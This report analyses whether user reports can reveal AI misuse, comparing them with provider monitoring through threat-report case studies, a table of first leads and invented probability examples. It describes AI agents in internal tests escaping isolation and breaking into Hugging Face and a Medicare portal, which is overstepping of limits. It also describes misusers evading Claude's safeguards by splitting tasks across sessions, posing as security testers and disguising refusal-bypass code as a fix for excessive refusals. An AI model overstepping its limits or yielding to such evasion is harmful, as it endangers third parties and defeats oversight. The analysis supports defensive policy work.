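A provider might announce that reports of dangerous advice fell from 1,000 to 700 after an update. If conversations fell from 100 million to 50 million over the same period, reports rose from 10 to 14 per million conversations. Outsiders need conversation counts for each language and model version as well as in total, because a lower report rate in English could hide a higher one in Swahili.

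Changes to category definitions can also distort trends in reports. If the provider moved advice about eating disorders from "dangerous advice" to "self-harm", the first category would shrink with no change in the model. The provider should publish the date of every change to its categories or its form, and count reports under both the old and new headings for a few weeks. When it announces a striking result, it should also disclose how many categories it checked.

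Finally, each report needs a label for the version that gave the answer, and outsiders need to know when each version was in use. For example, OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance and later admitted that its release notes had too little information. Dai and colleagues date the update to the third week of April, while OpenAI gives 24 and 25 April. A researcher who relied on the earlier date could have blamed the new version for answers that the old one gave.

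Even good labels may not be enough to identify the cause of a pattern. The rise in distorting conversations among rated Claude chats coincided roughly with the release of two new models in 2025, but it built up over several months. Sharma, McCain and colleagues concluded that the new models could not fully explain it. To separate the models' effect from that of their users, an outsider would need figures for two versions in use at the same time, with users assigned to them at random, and only the provider can supply those figures. If the provider considers its traffic figures commercially sensitive, it could give the exact numbers to an independent auditor and publish rounded ones.

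## Whether user reports can reveal catastrophic misuse

Most reports come from people who object to something a model did. In catastrophic misuse, such as deliberate work towards a mass-casualty weapon or a major cyberattack, the user wants what the model produces. Someone who asks how to make a pathogen spread more easily and gets a useful answer has no reason to complain, and a report would incriminate them. This is the main objection to relying on user reports for the worst harms, and the little data available fits it. People who provoked BlenderBot 3 into inappropriate messages were less likely than other users to flag them.

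Someone misusing a model might complain when it refuses a request. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a platform that gave virologists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Claude refused some of their requests, so the developer had Claude write code to send such requests to more permissive models, and described the job to Claude as a fix for excessive refusals. A chemist doing legitimate work might make the same complaint, so the provider's staff should read the conversation behind any complaint about a refusal on a weapons topic. But a misuser who can switch models has little reason to write to the provider.

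### Who else might see something

Victims of a fraud or a cyberattack may notice that something is wrong, but they rarely know that a model was involved. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on over 20 dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, the personas chatted with at least 25,000 users. The studio's software tracked users who began to suspect they were talking to a bot. Those users knew only the name of the app, such as LUMA or KIRA, and the studio had instructed the personas never to admit they were automated. Someone who wanted to report the fraud had no way of knowing that Anthropic was one of the companies to tell.

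People who receive a scam message sometimes show it to a chatbot. OpenAI's October 2025 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it. OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT correctly identify the scam in every scam operation it had disrupted since its previous report. Pasting in a suspicious message is close to filing a report, so the provider could offer to pass the message to its fraud investigators, who might recognise text that ChatGPT had written for the scammer.

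A misuser's associates can see the most before any harm occurs, but they may share the misuser's aims or fear him. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network of accounts in Cambodia and says that some of their conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. Workers held in a scam compound have strong reasons to report it but may not be able to do so safely.

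A deployer can notice misuse of its own account. One French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. He mixed his traffic with that of the keys' owners, so Anthropic could mistake it for theirs. But an owner may notice a strange bill and can tell the provider which key and which hours to check, which makes such a report unusually easy to verify.

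An innocent user may also receive dangerous material without asking for it. Suppose a farmer asks why two pesticides made him ill, and the model also explains how to make the fumes deadlier. His report shows that a safeguard failed on an ordinary question, and the provider can repair it before somebody exploits it, even though the report doesn't identify anyone misusing the model. Such reports may be the most valuable contribution ordinary users can make, but they won't expose weaknesses that appear only under elaborate jailbreaks, because ordinary users don't write those.

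People who report a dangerous answer may name the wrong model. According to Anthropic, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and displayed the answers as Kimi's. A criminal reseller did the reverse, selling cheap "Claude" access that led to a different model. In both cases, a customer who reported a dangerous answer would have sent the report to a company whose model hadn't written it.

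### Weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and propaganda

Weapons work has the fewest witnesses. Anthropic found a cell in northern Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and splitting the work across many sessions to hide its purpose. Outsiders probably had nothing to see until the cell test-fired a rocket. In biology, laboratory colleagues might see plans and results without recognising them as weapons work. Anthropic cites the Soviet Biopreparat programme, where thousands of researchers worked on biological weapons, most of them believing they were doing basic or defensive research.

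A cyberattack has more witnesses, and some are experts. Security staff at the target can see unusual connections and missing files, but not the conversation in which somebody planned the theft. They may also notice the attack too late. In one breach that Anthropic describes, criminals went from a single stolen code to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

Fraud reaches many more people, and some of them eventually realise that they have lost money. Propaganda may reach more still, but hardly any of the people who see it can recognise it as the work of a model. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a network that wrote both social media posts and the replies to them. It generated 220 comments about a Pakistani activist, and the TikTok video attacking her displayed 199. A viewer would have seen only an unpleasant video and a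 lot of people agreeing with it. Evidence of coordination is often visible only to someone who compares many accounts. Anthropic noticed, for example, that about 70 fake news sites had published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other.

The types of misuse with the most witnesses are usually the least catastrophic. Victims' reports would also come too late to prevent a mass-casualty attack, which may happen only once. Fraud, by contrast, harms people one after another, so a report from an early victim can protect later ones.

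### One secret project and one mass fraud

The figures in this comparison are invented. Suppose a small group is secretly using a model to develop a weapon. There is a 0.2 chance that someone outside the group sees the model's output, a 0.3 chance that this person recognises it as dangerous, a 0.5 chance that they trace it to a particular model, and a 0.1 chance that they report it. The chance that the provider receives a report is

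0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.003

or three in 1,000. A better form would help only a little. If every witness who got as far as tracing the output then reported it, the chance would still be only 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03, and 97% of such projects would produce no report. Accepting reports from people who can't name the model would at most double the original figure to 0.006. The provider has very little influence over whether an outsider sees the output in the first place.

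Now suppose that a fraud reaches 100,000 people, each of whom has a 0.0001 chance of reporting it to the provider:

100,000 × 0.0001 = 10 reports

If people report independently, the chance that nobody reports the fraud is about one in 22,000. The fraud is more likely to be reported than the weapons project only because so many people could report it. Each target is 30 times less likely to report than the weapons project is to produce a report. At the same invented rate, the 25,000 known targets of the dating apps would send 2.5 reports on average, with about an 8% chance of sending none.

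Ten reports may still not be enough to expose the fraud, because somebody has to realise that they describe the same operation. That is hard if the reports name eight different apps and arrive over six months among thousands of other complaints.

### How providers found the misuse they have published

Threat reports from AI companies partly test this reasoning, because some name the source of the first lead. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against about 30 organisations, which Anthropic attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers persuaded Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. This hid the campaign long enough for them to launch it, but Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity in mid-September 2025. The report mentions no warning from a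 target, and Anthropic itself notified the affected organisations.

OpenAI's reports are often less specific about how it found the misuse. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who posed as law firms and offered to recover money that people had lost to earlier scams. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms issued public alerts, so outsiders had noticed the scams, but OpenAI doesn't say whether an alert led it to the accounts. In the February 2025 report of the same title, OpenAI credits its own tools with detecting two operations that appeared to come from China. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) started from hacking and propaganda groups that Google already tracked and examined how they used Gemini.

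| Published by | Misuse | Who noticed first, and how |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Espionage against about 30 organisations | Anthropic, through its own detection |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Pro-Russian radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, investigators who sent a tip |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics | OpenAI, which sent a tip about activity on its own platform |
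| Anthropic, September 2026 | Seven other influence operations | Anthropic, through detection systems or its own investigations |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Six cases of weapons development, procurement or intelligence gathering | Anthropic, through detection or its own investigations |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Research to make the chikungunya virus more dangerous | Anthropic, after a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application |
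| Anthropic, September 2026 | Dating apps with fake users | No first lead given |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Investment, romance and gambling scams run from Cambodia | WhatsApp, which sent a lead |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Fake law firms | No first lead given; the FBI and a law firm issued alerts |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Malware and phishing by Korean- and Chinese-language users | No first lead given; overlaps with reports by three security companies |
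| OpenAI, June 2025 | Posts and replies promoting China's interests | OpenAI, through its own detection |
| OpenAI, February 2025 | A surveillance project and anti-American articles | OpenAI, using its own tools |
| Google, January 2025 | Use of Gemini by government-backed hackers and propagandists | Google, starting from groups it already tracked |

The table covers 21 cases, excluding Google's groups and the rows with no first lead. Three began with outside tips, all from organisations. None of the published accounts credits an ordinary user.

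Users may have contributed indirectly. WhatsApp lets people report messages, so the lead it gave OpenAI could have begun with a report from someone who received a scam message. Targets are better placed to report a scam to the messaging service than to an AI provider, because they know which service delivered the message but not which model wrote it. An AI provider may therefore learn more about fraud by working closely with WhatsApp's investigators than by improving its own reporting form.

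#### Why the table may mislead

Providers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic calls its published examples the most notable and novel it has found, and warns that they aren't typical. In a separate study, it analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, far more than it has described individually. A provider has an obvious reason to prefer cases that make its detection look good, and it may also leave out a tip to protect the person who sent it.

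Specialist investigators write threat reports, so the reports may omit misuse that a support team discovered through a complaint and resolved with a ban. They also omit misuse that nobody detected. If monitoring is better at finding careless criminals than careful ones, the published cases will make monitoring look more effective than it is.

Even if these 21 cases were a random sample, finding no user reports among them would put the 95% upper limit at about 3 / 21, or 14%, so user reports could still be the source of roughly one discovery in seven. The table is reasonable evidence that monitoring finds misuse that users don't report, but it is little help in estimating how much misuse escapes both monitoring and user reports.

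### Incidents caused by providers' own agents

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (summarized in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). The main objection to user reports doesn't apply here, because there was no satisfied user who wanted to keep the attack secret. Hugging Face was affected without being a user, and it had its own security records and a strong interest in finding out what had happened.

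Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and announced this the next day (OpenAI, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the discovery from an OpenAI talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI found out that it was responsible when, after an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled.

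On this account, Hugging Face had cut off the credentials before OpenAI asked, and it supplied the fact that connected OpenAI's investigation to a known breach. But OpenAI's own investigation had prompted the call, so the outside information completed a discovery that OpenAI had begun. The dates don't show whether the public disclosure on 16 July had also made OpenAI's staff look harder.

OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says that the safeguards it uses for its public products would have detected the incident. If so, the easiest improvement would have been to apply the same monitoring to internal tests, instead of relying on a victim to report the problem. But this is the company's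 own assessment after the event. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so it didn't cover the earlier warnings.

Hugging Face was also an unusually capable witness. Fortune (2026) reported that it published its own technical account of the breach by the end of July. Another incident took much longer to come to light, as OpenAI learned only in August that in June its agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. For about two months, neither OpenAI's monitoring nor an outside report had alerted it, and the dates alone don't show which eventually did.

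An organisation that finds an intruder in its systems usually can't tell whether it was an AI agent or, if so, whose. Providers should therefore have a staffed security contact that accepts times and network addresses from organisations that can't name a model. Better still, providers could agree to pass such reports to each other, so that each company searches its own records, including those of its internal tests.

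### What counter-terrorism tip lines suggest

California has not yet published figures from its public mechanism for reporting AI incidents, so the closest evidence on tips about rare, catastrophic plans comes from policing.

People around an attacker often know something about his plans. In *Bombing Alone*, Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014) studied 119 people who had carried out or planned terrorist attacks alone or nearly alone in Europe and the United States. In 64% of cases, the attacker had told family or friends of his intention. This is much more encouraging than the invented 0.2 chance that an outsider sees a secret project, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because a man may tell his sister that he wants to attack a train station without showing her a conversation with a chatbot. The study also included only people whom the authorities had identified, so it can't show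 how often a plotter who told nobody went undetected.

Police find the public's tips useful surprisingly often. British counter-terrorism police received about 31,000 tips in 2017 and said that about 6,600 of them, or 21%, produced useful intelligence. Useful intelligence can be just one more detail about somebody they were already watching, so these tips did not each reveal a plot.

The American record looks worse. In a 2008 audit, the US Justice Department's Inspector General wrote that the FBI had logged about 108,000 potential terrorist threats, suspicious incidents and watchlist encounters between July 2004 and November 2007. The FBI judged that the overwhelming majority had no connection to terrorism. Still, entries in the log led to more than 600 criminal and terrorism investigations in about 15 months. Many entries came from other agencies, so the audit doesn't give a success rate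 for reports from the public.

Relatives find it hard to report someone they love. For *Community Reporting Thresholds*, Thomas, Grossman and colleagues (2017) interviewed people in Britain about what they would do if someone close to them became involved in violent extremism. Many would first try to handle it within the family, and would rather talk to a local police officer face to face than use a phone line or a web form. A chatbot provider can't offer that kind of conversation and probably shouldn't try to.

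Tip lines are weak evidence that a provider's report form would produce similar results, because police can compare a tip about a person with criminal records, travel and earlier tips, while a provider mostly has the conversations. A woman who thinks her brother is building a bomb should call the police, whether or not she knows that he used ChatGPT. The provider's form can help by showing the right phone number as soon as someone chooses a category such as weapons or planned violence. It can also ask for the brother's email address or username, so that staff can find his account and decide whether they have anything to refer to the police.

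### User reports against automated monitoring

The best argument for user reports as a supplement to monitoring is that monitoring often captures only separate pieces of a harmful project. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that much threat activity falls into a grey zone of tasks such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website. An Iranian spyware developer made ten openly malicious requests to Claude, which refused nine of them. When he broke the work into small tasks and spread them over later sessions, Claude's safeguards were less consistent. His target would have seen the assembled result, such as a fake antivirus login page. If the target reported the page to somebody who knew what to look for, the report could help connect pieces that a classifier had treated as harmless.

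Monitoring also misses some obvious misuse. In one of the surveillance cases Anthropic describes, Claude complied with a Chinese security agency's requests across many sessions without any safeguard intervening. A report from an employee or a target could have exposed this, even if such a report was unlikely. Providers already need a reporting channel for everyday harms, so adding a weapons category and a small team to read those reports costs relatively little.

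The best argument against relying on user reports to find catastrophic misuse is that skilled reviewers are scarce, and time spent on reports leaves them less time to search for misusers no one will report. Anthropic recently reviewed 30 days of activity associated with state institutions it considers adversarial and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have been used to cause harm. Users would have reported few, if any, of them, because the researchers were getting the help they wanted.

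A second invented example illustrates the trade-off. Suppose 50 secret weapons projects use a provider's model in a year, and monitoring finds 20% of them, or ten. With a 0.003 chance of a report for each project, user reports would reveal 0.15 projects a year, or about one every seven years. Now suppose the provider moves some investigators to reading user reports, and monitoring finds only 18%. The provider misses one more project each year. To make up for it, the chance of a report would have to rise from 0.003 to 0.023. But only three projects in 100 have an outside witness who could report to the right provider. About three-quarters of those witnesses would have to report, instead of one in ten, and changes to a reporting form are unlikely to achieve that.

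The conclusion depends on the invented figures, particularly the 20%. If monitoring found only 1% of such projects, neither method would work well, and the provider should probably worry more about improving monitoring than about how to divide its staff. The trade-off also disappears if different people do the two jobs. Support staff can handle complaints about wrong dates and rude jokes, while investigators see only the reports that someone has marked as involving weapons, major cyberattacks or suspicious accounts. Even then, a good filter may pass more than a hundred false alarms for every severe report, so the provider should limit the share of investigators' time spent on these reports.

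On balance, a provider that wants to detect catastrophic misuse should put most of its effort into monitoring and investigation. It should still keep a short, well-staffed route for severe reports and try especially hard to reach people who can provide strong leads, such as customers whose keys were stolen, security companies, messaging services and organisations that have just found an intruder in their systems.

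#### Where monitoring is blind

Some customers pay for zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep their conversations. The virologists' platform used such a service to hide content. After Anthropic banned its accounts in May 2026, the operator regained access within days, and its customers continued to reach Claude through partners that offered zero data retention. A classifier can still block a request as it arrives, as one did in this case, but investigators can't later read conversations that nobody stored. A report from a user of the platform could have given investigators some of the missing content if it included the conversation.

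User reports could reveal misuse of downloaded models, which the provider can't monitor at all. But the provider also can't ban the user or recall the model, so even an accurate report gives it little to act on. If a report describes a planned attack, almost no one but the police can use the information.

Misusers can also switch from a monitored model to one they run privately partway through a project. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards, nearly every mobile line in the country. Anthropic banned his account, but the ban had no effect on the finished platform because it ran on local models. The millions of people under surveillance could not have known how it worked. An engineer at one of the phone companies, or someone at the intelligence service that ordered the platform, might have known enough to report it, but a report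 could have helped Anthropic only while the consultant was still using Claude to build it.
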